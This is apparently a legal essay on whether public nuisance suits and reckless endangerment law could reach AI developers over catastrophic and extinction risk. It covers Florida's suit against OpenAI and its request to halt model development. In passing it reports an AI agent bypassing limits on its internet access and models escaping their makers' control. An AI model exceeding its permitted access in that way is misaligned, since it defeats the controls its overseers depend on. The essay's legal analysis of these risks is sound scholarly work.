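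Cities and states then sued for money under state law, often accusing oil companies of misleading the public about climate change. A federal appeals court rejected New York City's suit in 2021 because it found one state's law unsuited to regulating global emissions. Hawaii's supreme court let Honolulu's suit proceed in 2023, and Colorado's let Boulder's proceed in 2025. In 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the oil companies' appeal in the Boulder case. A broad ruling against Boulder could also weaken a state's suit over AI models trained elsewhere.

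New Mexico has had the most notable success against a technology company. In 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million. In August the state also won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*. Florida and New Mexico both rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child-safety claims, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An appeal could still change the New Mexico result, but the order is a useful precedent for suits against AI companies because Meta, unlike a paint maker, still runs the service at issue.

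### Florida's suit against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, most of them about deceptive trade practices, negligence and defective design. The last is public nuisance, which the complaint defines as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, a looser definition than the Restatement's. It alleges that OpenAI and Altman have interfered with the right to "public health, safety, and peace" throughout Florida. It also alleges that they knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT would encourage self-harm, violence and eating disorders and cause addiction and cognitive decline, particularly among teenagers.

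Florida wants money and an injunction to abate the nuisance. It also seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation under its consumer protection law. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman treats ChatGPT as a defective* called the nuisance theory an unusual approach that could set a precedent for chatbots.

These are present harms to users and the people around them. The nuisance claim does not mention extinction. Elsewhere, the complaint mentions it mostly as evidence of Altman's attitude, quoting, for example, a 2015 interview in which he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In the defective design claim, the Florida Attorney General does list human extinction among the dangers that outweigh ChatGPT's benefits, but the next paragraph returns to suicide, violence and addiction.

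Florida precedent is a problem for the state. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County asked the courts to order gun companies to redesign their weapons and to declare their business methods a public nuisance. A Florida appeals court refused, describing the suit as an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary". OpenAI can make the same argument about chatbots. The state can answer that OpenAI, unlike a gun maker, keeps control of what it sells.

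The state's design defect claims also depend on calling ChatGPT a product, which could lead a judge to conclude that product liability law should govern the whole dispute. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts accept that argument, OpenAI and other chatbot companies will find it harder to use rulings like Ohio's, which protect the sellers of products from nuisance claims.

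No court has decided whether ChatGPT is a nuisance. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court in July, arguing that one claim relied on a federal children's privacy law. A federal judge sent it back to the state court in Highlands County, Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him personally.

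### The request to stop new models

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction. He argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. Five of his six requests concern matters such as children's access and claims that ChatGPT is safe. The other is much more ambitious and would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval while the case continues.

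The evidence for this request goes well beyond harm to teenagers. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* says the motion covers the July attack on Hugging Face and warns of existential risk. It quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, and Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Uthmeier treats such remarks as an invitation, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," in a passage quoted by Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

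OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models a few days earlier, after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than one company. The pause weakens the case for an emergency order, because a judge may see little need to forbid something that has stopped. But OpenAI can end the pause whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, and Florida wants somebody else to make that decision.

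The motion is therefore the closest any state has come to suing over extinction, although its legal basis is narrower than its warnings. It seeks the injunction under Florida's consumer protection statute, which the state argues requires it to show only a clear legal right to relief. Tom's Hardware points out that the statute provides for orders effective throughout Florida, which may not help with models trained elsewhere. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

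California's later suit against OpenAI, also over the Hugging Face attack, does not claim public nuisance. Sostav reports that the state is suing under its law against unfair business practices and argues that testing powerful models without enough protection may do the public more harm than good.

### Deepfakes and the private plaintiff

In another AI case, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, an individual rather than a government brought a nuisance claim. The plaintiff in this federal suit in New York alleges that xAI's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She has sued the developer but not those users. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists public nuisance among her claims, alongside negligence, defective design and violation of privacy. The court had not ruled on them when that article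 appeared in February.

Her injury is personal, which helps her meet the special-injury rule but makes it harder to show that a public right was violated. Under the Restatement's approach, a woman's right not to have a company's software produce fake sexual images of her looks like the individual right not to be defamed or assaulted. If so, even a thousand victims would have only separate private claims. She could answer that the chatbot damages something the public shares by making it unsafe for anyone to post a photograph online. Whichever way the court decides, the case concerns an injury to one person that has already happened.

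### A complaint about extinction

Suppose an attorney general learns that a developer is about to train a model far more capable than any now in use. She alleges a substantial chance that the developer will lose control of the model and everyone will die. She asks a judge to stop the training until independent experts have approved the safeguards.

Her claim to be protecting a public right is fairly strong, because extinction is indivisible in a way that lead poisoning is not. A family can remove the lead paint from its own house, but nobody can protect just one household from extinction. Extinction would also destroy things that no individual owns, including the state itself. The developer would quote Rhode Island's supreme court and argue that each person's right not to be killed is private, even if eight billion people hold it. But even a court that restricts public rights to shared resources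 could reasonably count the continued existence of the community as one.

The attorney general would have more trouble proving an interference, because nothing has happened yet. She could compare the developer to someone who stores explosives in a city and so endangers the neighbours before anything explodes. The comparison works legally, but the developer would dispute the danger, as it would in a strict liability case. Judges also demand strong evidence before they forbid conduct that has not yet caused harm.

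She would argue that the danger was unreasonable because of its size and what the developer knew. The ConAgra decision would help her in California, because the court held paint companies liable for promoting a product they knew was hazardous. Executives' public warnings about AI would help show that the developer knew of the danger. The developer would answer that it had described an uncertain risk and tried to reduce it, whereas the paint companies had advertised their paint as suitable for homes.

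The developer would also point to the benefits of AI and to its own compliance with the law. Judges usually weigh the usefulness of an activity, and the Restatement's commentary suggests that conduct a legislature has fully authorised is not a nuisance. Compliance is a weak defence for now, because California and New York require developers to publish a safety plan but do not authorise whatever risk the plan describes. A licence granted after a government had examined the particular model would be a much better defence.

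A government could prove control more easily against an AI developer than against Johnson & Johnson, because the developer can stop the training at any time. Only a company that had already published the model's weights would resemble the paint makers, since a court order against it would not remove the copies on other people's machines.

Causation is more difficult. The developer would argue that stopping one company achieves little if its competitors carry on. Courts have long rejected a similar excuse in pollution cases, because a factory that pollutes a river is responsible for its own contribution even if other factories pollute it too. But a river gets a little cleaner when one factory stops, whereas a pause by one AI developer might let a less careful one take the lead. The attorney general could sue several companies together, but developers in China would be unlikely to obey the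 court.

An abatement fund can pay for drug treatment or lead paint removal, but it could not make a dangerous AI model safe or repair the damage after extinction. A settlement that gave the state a few billion dollars and let training continue could therefore be harmful. The attorney general would need a court order governing conduct, such as one requiring a pause, better security or outside approval. If the order required outside approval, the judge would have to specify what the experts must find before they approve, and might have to supervise the arrangement for years.

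A state court's order would also have effects far beyond the state. A judge in Highlands County, where Florida filed its case and about 100,000 people live, may soon have to decide whether a California company can develop models for customers all over the world. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to act outside their own state, but the US Constitution limits how far one state may regulate business in the others. Congress could also displace state claims. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Hindustan Times. The executive order does not itself abolish state tort law, and until Congress passes a law comparable to the Clean Air Act, *AEP* does not prevent a state from suing under its own nuisance law.

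### Should judges decide this?

Even if the attorney general could satisfy every element, a judge might think the decision belonged to a legislature. Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, argues that legislatures should decide what counts as a public nuisance. In *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?* (2011), he describes public nuisance as a public action for protecting public rights, with more in common with criminal law than with a suit for damages. In a 2023 essay, *The New Public Nuisance*, he calls the recent suits illegitimate because the phrase "unreasonable interference" gives judges so little guidance that they end up making policy.

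Merrill also objects to how these suits work in practice. State officials often hire private law firms that take a share of the proceeds, which may steer suits toward defendants with money rather than more serious dangers, and governments don't always spend what they win on the problem they sued over. Florida's complaint lists lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, beside the state's own, though this doesn't show how the state will pay them. A suit over extinction risk would be unattractive to any firm that depended on a share of the award, because its main purpose would be to win a court order rather than money.

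Leslie Kendrick, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends a wider use of the doctrine in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023). She accepts that the suits have drawbacks, but thinks critics exaggerate how far they depart from tradition. Officials have used public nuisance against very different problems for centuries, and the common law has always developed by applying broad standards to new facts. She also argues that an imperfect lawsuit may be better than nothing when legislatures and regulators have failed to deal with a serious public harm.

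Extinction risk makes both arguments stronger. Kendrick's point about regulatory failure matters more if the failure could kill everyone, because voters could not correct it afterwards. But the opioid suits began with records of deaths and pills, whereas a judge in an extinction case would have to decide what probability of extinction is tolerable with very little evidence and no legal rule to guide her. She would be weighing the future benefits of a technology against the survival of humanity, which is far from an ordinary judicial question.

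Merrill's objection is weaker against a short order than against a permanent ban. A judge who stopped one training run for three months, so that outside experts could examine it, would not have to decide how much risk humanity should accept. A legislature could use the time to act, and it could overturn the ruling if it disagreed. But in a competitive industry, even a temporary delay affects which companies get ahead, and if a court keeps renewing the order, it becomes a ban that no legislature approved.

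A legislature could remove much of the problem by defining the nuisance itself. In 2021, New York made it a public nuisance for gun companies to knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable sales and marketing, and a federal appeals court upheld the statute in 2025. A similar statute for AI could forbid training above a stated amount of computing power without outside approval and let the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone who tried. The attorney general would then have to prove that the company had broken this rule, without having to persuade a judge that the model might kill everyone.

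## When is risk-taking a crime though nobody is hurt?

New York's 2021 gun statute covers companies that endanger the public "recklessly", a word with a narrower meaning in criminal law than in everyday speech. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), an annotated edition of the 1962 text, people are reckless only if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk and doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A prosecutor has to prove every part of this definition.

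### What counts as reckless

Suppose an inspector tells a landlord that the boiler in an empty flat is leaking carbon monoxide and would cost $400 to repair. The landlord rents the flat to a student the same day, without repairing the boiler or warning her.

He has consciously disregarded a risk because he knew about it and went ahead. If he had overlooked the inspector's letter, he would not have been reckless, but he might have been criminally negligent, which under the Code means that he should have been aware of the risk. If he had left the letter unopened because he suspected what it said, a jury could decide that he was aware of the risk.

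Prosecutors often prove awareness by showing that someone had warned the defendant. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. People had told her to muzzle and train the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. She was charged with murder under California law, which doesn't use the Code's wording, but the state's supreme court similarly asked whether she was aware that her conduct endangered someone's life.

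The Code is less clear about how much of the risk a person must recognise. If the landlord believed the leak had a one in a million chance of hurting anyone, it is hard to say he consciously disregarded a substantial risk, even if the true chance was one in ten. But if he knew the chance was one in ten and thought this acceptable, his opinion would not protect him, because the jury decides whether the risk was justified.

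A risk can be substantial and still be justifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the chief drafter of the Model Penal Code, who said that a surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient has no safer chance of survival. The landlord's only reasons, by contrast, were to save $400 and start collecting rent sooner.

The requirement of a gross deviation excludes ordinary carelessness. A driver who glances at his phone and hits a pedestrian may owe her damages for negligence, but a jury would have to find his conduct considerably worse than that to convict him of a crime of recklessness. Criminal negligence also requires a gross deviation, and differs from recklessness mainly in that the defendant need not have been aware of the risk.

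Recklessness also differs from intent. A landlord who wants the student to die acts purposely, and one who is practically certain that the gas will kill her acts knowingly. A reckless landlord may hope that she will be fine. Under the Code, recklessness is usually enough for a conviction if a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, but negligence is not.

### How likely must the harm be?

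The Code doesn't specify how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as substantial, so courts have had to decide case by case.

In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1945, 17-year-old James Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his 13-year-old friend William Long. Malone held a five-chamber revolver containing one cartridge against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had put the cartridge in a chamber where he didn't expect it to fire.

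In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder. It put the chance of killing Long at 60% or more, because Malone had pulled the trigger on three of the five chambers. He had not meant to kill his friend, but the court held that such gross recklessness amounted to malice, the mental state required for murder. Similarly, the Model Penal Code treats a reckless killing as manslaughter, or as murder if the killer showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life".

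The law requires far less than a sixty per cent risk. In 1997, at Vail, Colorado, Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, lost control on a steep run and hit and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. A lower court threw out the charge because it thought a risk was substantial only if death was more likely than not.

The Colorado Supreme Court reinstated the charge in *People v. Hall* (2000). It held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is well below 50%, because a court must also consider how serious the harm would be. Its example was Russian roulette played on another person, where the risk is clearly substantial although the chance of death is no more than one in six. The court accepted that skiing rarely kills bystanders, but said a jury could find that skiing as fast and wildly as Hall allegedly did was much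 more dangerous. The jury later convicted him of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, which suggests it was not convinced he had been aware of the risk.

Neither case sets a minimum. On the Colorado court's reasoning, a one in 100 chance of killing someone could be substantial even though the same chance of bruising someone would not be. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander would drop the requirement that the risk be substantial. If someone, just for fun, builds a device with a one in a million chance of killing a stranger, Alexander thinks the person is reckless because nothing justifies even so small a risk. His argument is persuasive about the device, but his rule would also require juries to assess people's reasons for taking ordinary risks, such as driving across town for ice cream. Requiring a substantial risk keeps most of these cases out of the criminal courts.

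### Reckless endangerment and risking a catastrophe

Malone's first two pulls of the trigger did not hurt anyone. If he had stopped there, he would have been guilty of reckless endangerment under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code. The section covers any kind of reckless conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Before the Code, many states punished only particular kinds of recklessness, such as reckless driving or careless use of guns.

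Section 220.2, which the Code's explanatory notes call "an innovation in American law", covers larger dangers. It punishes people who cause a catastrophe, and also people who recklessly create a risk of one by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means. The Code lists floods, avalanches, collapsing buildings, poison gas, radioactive material and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Unlike reckless endangerment, this offence can apply when only property is in danger. The section also punishes people who knowingly or recklessly fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a catastrophe, if they had a legal duty to do so or took part in creating the danger.

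Pennsylvania adopted both sections in the 1970s, but it made the catastrophe offences more serious. The maximum prison terms are in brackets.

| Conduct | Model Penal Code | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessly endangering another person | Misdemeanour (1 year) | Second-degree misdemeanour (2 years) |
| Recklessly risking a catastrophe | Misdemeanour (1 year) | Third-degree felony (7 years) |
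| Recklessly causing a catastrophe | Third-degree felony (5 years) | Second-degree felony (10 years) |
| Causing a catastrophe on purpose or knowingly | Second-degree felony (10 years) | First-degree felony (20 years) |

Pennsylvania's courts define a catastrophe as widespread injury or damage, without giving a number of victims. Under New Jersey's version of the offence, serious injury to five or more people counts.

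The leading Pennsylvania case concerns Pier 34 in Philadelphia, where Michael Asbell and Eli Karetny ran a nightclub. Castille (2005) set out the prosecution's evidence in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny*. In 1995 engineers told the two men to rebuild the pier, but they chose cheaper work to stabilise it and soon stopped paying for monitoring. In 1999 an engineer found a large crack and again recommended monitoring. Asbell replied that he would learn nothing new from it.

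On the morning of 18 May 2000, another engineer told them that the pier would probably collapse between 8 and 9 that evening, when the tide went out. Karetny had employees cover the gaps in the deck with steel plates, a rug and large flowerpots. The club opened as usual. At about 8 p.m. the pier fell into the Delaware River, killing three women and injuring 43 other people.

Prosecutors charged each man with three counts of involuntary manslaughter, 43 of reckless endangerment, conspiracy, risking a catastrophe and failing to prevent one. The trial judge found enough evidence of recklessness but dismissed the charge of risking a catastrophe, because the men had not used any of the forces on the statute's list. An appeal court agreed, reasoning that the men had only failed to stop an old pier from collapsing.

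The state's supreme court disagreed and sent the charge to trial. Castille wrote that the list was open-ended and that the means did not have to be inherently dangerous, as long as they could cause a catastrophe. He cited earlier cases about a dropped cigarette that started a fire and industrial waste that escaped from a mine into a river. A jury could also find that the men had done more than neglect the pier, since they had advertised the club, let customers in and hidden the cracks. He suggested the case would have been different if they had let an empty pier collapse.

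The two men had already paid the victims' families $29.6 million in a settlement, according to Weichselbaum (2005). They faced up to 14 years in prison on the restored charges of risking a catastrophe and conspiracy (Soteropoulos, 2005, *Felonies restored in pier collapse*). The catastrophe charge concerned the risk they had created, so in principle prosecutors could have brought it even if the pier had not collapsed that night.

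### Real danger and imagined danger

Recklessness depends partly on what the defendant believed, but endangerment usually also requires a real danger. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania appeal court held that a man who pointed an unloaded gun at police had not committed reckless endangerment, because he had frightened people without putting them in danger. In *Commonwealth v. Holguin*, also in 1978, the same court upheld the conviction of a man who pointed a loaded gun at people in a bar but never fired it.

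The first man would fare worse under the Model Penal Code. Section 211.2 presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if he thinks it isn't loaded. Pennsylvania left out that presumption when it adopted the offence. New York and Colorado also dropped the words "may place" and require conduct that creates a substantial risk.

Under the stricter rule, the landlord would not be guilty if the inspector had mixed up two addresses and the boiler was safe, because he would not have endangered the student, even though he was willing to. The law of attempt instead judges people on the facts as they believed them to be. Someone who pulls the trigger of an empty gun, believing it is loaded and meaning to kill, can therefore be convicted of attempted murder. Prosecutors can rarely use this rule against a reckless person, because he isn't trying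 to cause harm.

Courts treat the danger in Russian roulette as real even when the player survives, because the gun held a bullet and nobody knew whether it would fire, though in one sense the survivor was never going to be shot. In most cases, a court can determine whether there was a danger by examining a physical object, such as a gun or a boiler. That would be much harder if the danger depended on a disputed scientific theory, because the court might never learn whether the danger existed.

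### Britain and France

British prosecutors don't have to prove recklessness when a business exposes the public to danger. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they don't expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. Breaking this duty is a crime even if nobody is hurt.

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the cooling system of the museum in London. The museum argued that the prosecution had not shown that any bacteria had reached the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that a possibility of danger to passers-by was enough. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords added that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not cover trivial or fanciful risks.

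Once prosecutors have proved a risk, the employer must show that it could not reasonably have done more. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, held that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Act therefore makes it much easier to convict a careless business than American recklessness law does. Companies face unlimited fines and individuals face up to two years in prison, although a conviction for a safety offence carries less stigma than one for endangering life.

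French law is narrower. Article 223-1 of the penal code, in force since 1994, punishes a person who directly exposes someone else to an immediate risk of death or of an injury likely to cause permanent disability. The person must have done this by deliberately breaking a specific safety duty imposed by a law or regulation. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €15,000.

In 1999 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the conviction of snowboarders who had gone down a slope the local authorities had closed and set off an avalanche above an open run. The closure order created the specific duty that the offence requires. French courts don't require proof that offenders knew exactly what danger they were creating, so on this point the French offence requires less than recklessness does.

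The need for a specific duty can be a serious obstacle. Investigating judges placed Agnès Buzyn, a former health minister, under formal investigation for endangering others through her handling of the early Covid-19 pandemic. The Cour de cassation annulled that step in 2023 because none of the laws the judges relied on imposed a specific duty of care or safety on her. The court therefore did not need to consider how much danger, if any, her decisions had created. A French prosecutor would face the same obstacle with any danger that lawmakers had not yet regulated.

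### Should the law punish risk alone?

People control the risks they take better than they control the results. If two landlords each let a flat with the same kind of leaking boiler, and one tenant dies while the other survives because she happens to sleep with her window open, the landlords seem equally to blame. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan conclude that results should make no difference to how much punishment a person deserves. On their view, endangerment is the central case of crime rather than a lesser version of it.

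In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff argues that if an injury is serious enough for the law to forbid causing it, the law also has reason to forbid creating a risk of it. He treats endangering people as a separate wrong from attacking them, one in which a person shows too little concern for others' safety. An attacker has failed if the victim escapes, whereas the landlord would be relieved to find the student alive. But Duff also thinks someone who causes a death has more to answer for than someone who only risks one. That view fits existing law better than Alexander and Ferzan's does. Malone received five to ten years in prison for murder, while the Code's maximum for reckless endangerment is one year.

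Duff also distinguishes between offences defined by danger, such as reckless endangerment, and rules that forbid conduct because it is usually dangerous, such as speed limits. The second kind also covers some people who endanger nobody. For example, an expert driver may be quite safe at 90 miles an hour on an empty road. Duff argues that drivers should still not make exceptions for themselves, because other people cannot check whether their confidence is justified and most drivers overrate their own skill.

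One objection to a general offence is that it gives people too little warning. Nobody can look up whether a risk is substantial, unjustifiable and a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct the way a driver can read a speed limit. In the Pier 34 case, two courts held that the statute did not cover the defendants' conduct, while Castille wrote that its language "could not be clearer". A nightclub owner can hardly be expected to understand a statute that judges read in opposite ways. But the Pier 34 owners could hardly have thought it lawful to fill a pier with customers on the evening it was expected to collapse. Vagueness is a more serious problem when the danger is uncertain and the activity is useful.

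Another objection is that enforcement depends heavily on luck and on prosecutors' choices. The police seldom hear about risks that cause no harm, and Malone, Hall, Asbell and Karetny all faced charges after someone had died. Even after a death, juries may be reluctant to convict. In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto. They argued that executives had known about a design flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company, as Just Security recounts. The prosecutors' case would have been even weaker without the deaths.

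Specific rules avoid much of this difficulty because a court has to decide only whether the defendant broke them. But they don't cover dangers that lawmakers have not foreseen, and this is the best reason to keep a general offence as well. The penalties for that offence should reflect the size of the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly risks killing thousands faces the same maximum as one who endangers a single neighbour: a year in prison and a fine of $1,000 or, if greater, twice his gain from the crime. Pennsylvania makes risking a catastrophe a felony, which is easier to defend.

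## Would a developer who expects some chance of extinction be criminally reckless?

People on online forums sometimes argue that prosecutors could already charge AI companies with reckless endangerment, because executives keep building technology that they admit might kill everyone. This lay argument addresses only awareness of the risk. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and that taking it was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct.

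Suppose the chief executive of an AI company writes to her board that the model they are about to train has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. She recommends going ahead because a competitor will train a similar model if they don't. The board agrees, the company trains the model, and nobody gets hurt.

### What did the executive know?

The memo would be excellent evidence of awareness, since it gives her own estimate for a particular model. Executives' public remarks are much vaguer. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, spoke of a 20% chance of annihilation. A jury could treat such remarks as evidence of the speaker's beliefs, but not as measurements of the danger. Amodei's phrase also covers disasters short of extinction, and neither man was talking about one training run at his own company.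 Someone who expects a 10% risk from fifty large training runs, spread evenly, expects only about 0.2% from each. He may also think that his competitors' models account for most of the risk.

Defence lawyers would add that a general fear is different from awareness of a specific risk. In 1976 an explosion at a Warner-Lambert chewing-gum factory in New York killed six workers. An insurance inspector had warned months earlier that dust from a powder used on the gum could explode. A grand jury indicted the company and several officers and employees for manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. New York's highest court threw out the charges in *People v. Warner-Lambert* (1980) because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants could have foreseen what set off the explosion.

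Those charges required proof that the defendants had caused a death. Reckless endangerment does not, so the ruling would not decide an AI case. But an executive who expects extinction and can't describe how it would happen is less able to foresee it than the factory's managers were to foresee a dust explosion. A prosecutor would want a memo that recorded her expectation and explained how the model might get out of control.

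### Is a one-in-a-million risk substantial?

If the memo had put the chance of extinction at one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 (8 billion ÷ 1 million). But each person's chance of dying would be one in a million, roughly the risk of driving a hundred miles in the United States. The table compares this with a contaminated food additive that everyone eats and that kills one person in a million at random.

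| | Extinction risk | Contaminated additive |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | One in a million | Practically certain |
| Most likely number of deaths | None | About 8,000 |

A company that knowingly sold the additive would be in serious legal trouble, because it would almost certainly kill somebody. Likewise, a man who fires into a crowd is more likely to hit someone if the crowd is larger. Extinction risk is different because either everyone dies or nobody does, so a larger population makes the outcome worse without making it more likely.

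Reckless endangerment under the Model Penal Code concerns danger to "another person", and prosecutors in the Philadelphia pier case brought a separate count for each of the 43 people injured. A one-in-a-million risk looks trivial when assessed for each person separately. The Code's separate offence of risking a catastrophe better suits the combined risk to everyone, because it concerns widespread injury. *People v. Hall*, the Colorado skiing case, also helps the prosecution, since the court held that a smaller probability can be substantial when the harm is more serious.

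Courts would more likely start with the probability of extinction and adjust for how bad the outcome would be. A jury would not have to multiply the probability by the number of deaths, which would treat a one in eight billion chance of extinction like killing one person. It could then reasonably acquit a developer who expected a one in a million chance of extinction. At the memo's 5%, the choice of method makes little difference, because each person on Earth has a one in twenty chance of dying and the expected toll is 400 million.

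### Could the risk be justified?

The chief executive would probably argue first that the benefits justify the risk. About 60 million people die each year, so to make up for 400 million expected deaths, her model would have to prevent every death for more than six years. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, saving 8,000 lives would be enough, and a single good drug could do that. Benefits are therefore a poor defence for a risk as large as hers, particularly if she could wait for better safeguards, though they are a serious defence for a very small risk. Her case also differs from that of a surgeon who may attempt a dangerous operation, because the patient can agree to it and is the one who stands to gain.

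The simple form of the developer's argument about her competitor is that the danger would exist without her, so she adds nothing to it. Criminal law doesn't generally accept this. A man who hands a gun to someone he knows is about to commit murder can't escape conviction by proving that his neighbour would have lent one.

A better version of this argument is that her company makes the world safer by building the technology first. Suppose the competitor acting alone would create a 5% risk of extinction, and her company's more careful model would bring the total down to 4%. She would then have prevented 80 million expected deaths, and it would be strange to call that unjustifiable. But if her entry made the competitor hurry and the total rose to 6%, she would have added 80 million. A jury would need evidence of which had happened. She has an obvious interest in believing that she lowered the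 risk, and the competitor can make the same argument about its own work.

The Model Penal Code has a defence for people who choose the lesser of two evils. Defendants cannot use it for a crime of recklessness if they recklessly created the situation that forced the choice, or were reckless in judging what it required. A company that helped start the AI race would therefore have difficulty relying on it.

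Safety work could help the developer more. A company that finds something alarming when it tests a model looks much less reckless if it stops than if it carries on. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay would be useful evidence for those companies. But safety work does not justify the remaining danger. The owners of the Philadelphia pier had paid for work to stabilise it, but it was still not safe to fill with customers. A thorough safety report can even help the prosecution if executives read and ignored it.

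Her remaining defence is that experts disagree. The philosopher Henry Shue has proposed that people stop arguing about exact probabilities when three conditions hold: the possible loss is massive, prevention isn't excessively costly, and the loss is likely enough to take seriously. The last condition requires that people understand how the loss would happen and that the circumstances that would produce it are building up. McKinnon (2017) relies on this test in *Endangering Humanity* but places AI among the dangers with far less evidence and reliable theory behind them than climate change. By McKinnon's description, AI therefore has trouble meeting Shue's last condition. Incidents in which models escape their makers' control improve the evidence for the early steps of a catastrophe, though not for the final one.

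### What if every company does the same?

The Code measures gross deviation against the conduct of a law-abiding person, so AI executives could not make their conduct acceptable just by all behaving alike. For example, a jury would compare drivers in an illegal street race with law-abiding drivers, even if every racer was doing a hundred miles an hour. Judge Hand made a similar point when he held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, even though most other owners didn't carry them either. But that was a negligence case, and the owners only had to pay damages.

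Still, jurors would find it harder to condemn an industry than a street race. The standard is how a law-abiding person would act in the defendant's situation, and a defence lawyer would argue that this situation includes competitors. The lawyer could also quote President Trump's 2025 executive order, under which AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as Hindustan Times reported. An executive order can't authorise a crime under state law, but it makes the defendant's conduct look less like a gross deviation from that standard.

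A company is therefore most at risk of conviction if it behaves worse than its competitors, for example by skipping a test that they all run. If every developer runs the test and then takes the same 5% risk, recklessness law is a much less dependable remedy, even though the danger may be just as great.

### Proof, fair notice and the choice to prosecute

The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a substantial risk of extinction existed, not that extinction was likely. Suppose one credible expert puts the risk at 10% and another says it is practically zero. A juror who trusts them equally might average their estimates and find a 5% risk. Another juror might think there is an even chance the model was never dangerous, and acquit. Acquittal seems closer to the usual rule, because the danger is part of the crime. Conviction would be somewhat easier in a state that kept the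 Code's phrase "may place", which covers possible danger, than in New York or Colorado.

A judge would also worry about fair notice. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans, but neither state sets a maximum probability of extinction. A company that had followed its plan could complain that nobody had told it which training runs were criminal. That complaint would sound weak if the company had written down a 5% chance of killing everyone, but fair if it thought the risk was one in 100,000.

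The United States has no general federal crime of reckless endangerment, so state or local officials would usually decide whether to bring charges. Extinction would kill the residents of every county, which gives more than 2,000 local prosecutors' offices an argument for acting. Most would have little reason to, because the case would require years of expert evidence and they would have no injured person to put in front of a jury. There is also a danger that one determined prosecutor might use a vague statute against a company she disliked for other reasons.

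### Who in the company is guilty?

In the made-up case, the same person estimated the risk and proposed taking it. In a real company, perhaps no one is aware of the whole risk. A safety researcher may know that a test went badly, an engineer may know that the model can reach the internet, and the chief executive may know only that the launch is on schedule.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned a failure to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew. Some other courts have been wary of this approach. The Model Penal Code is more demanding and, for most crimes, holds a company guilty only if its board or a senior manager authorised, carried out or recklessly tolerated the conduct.

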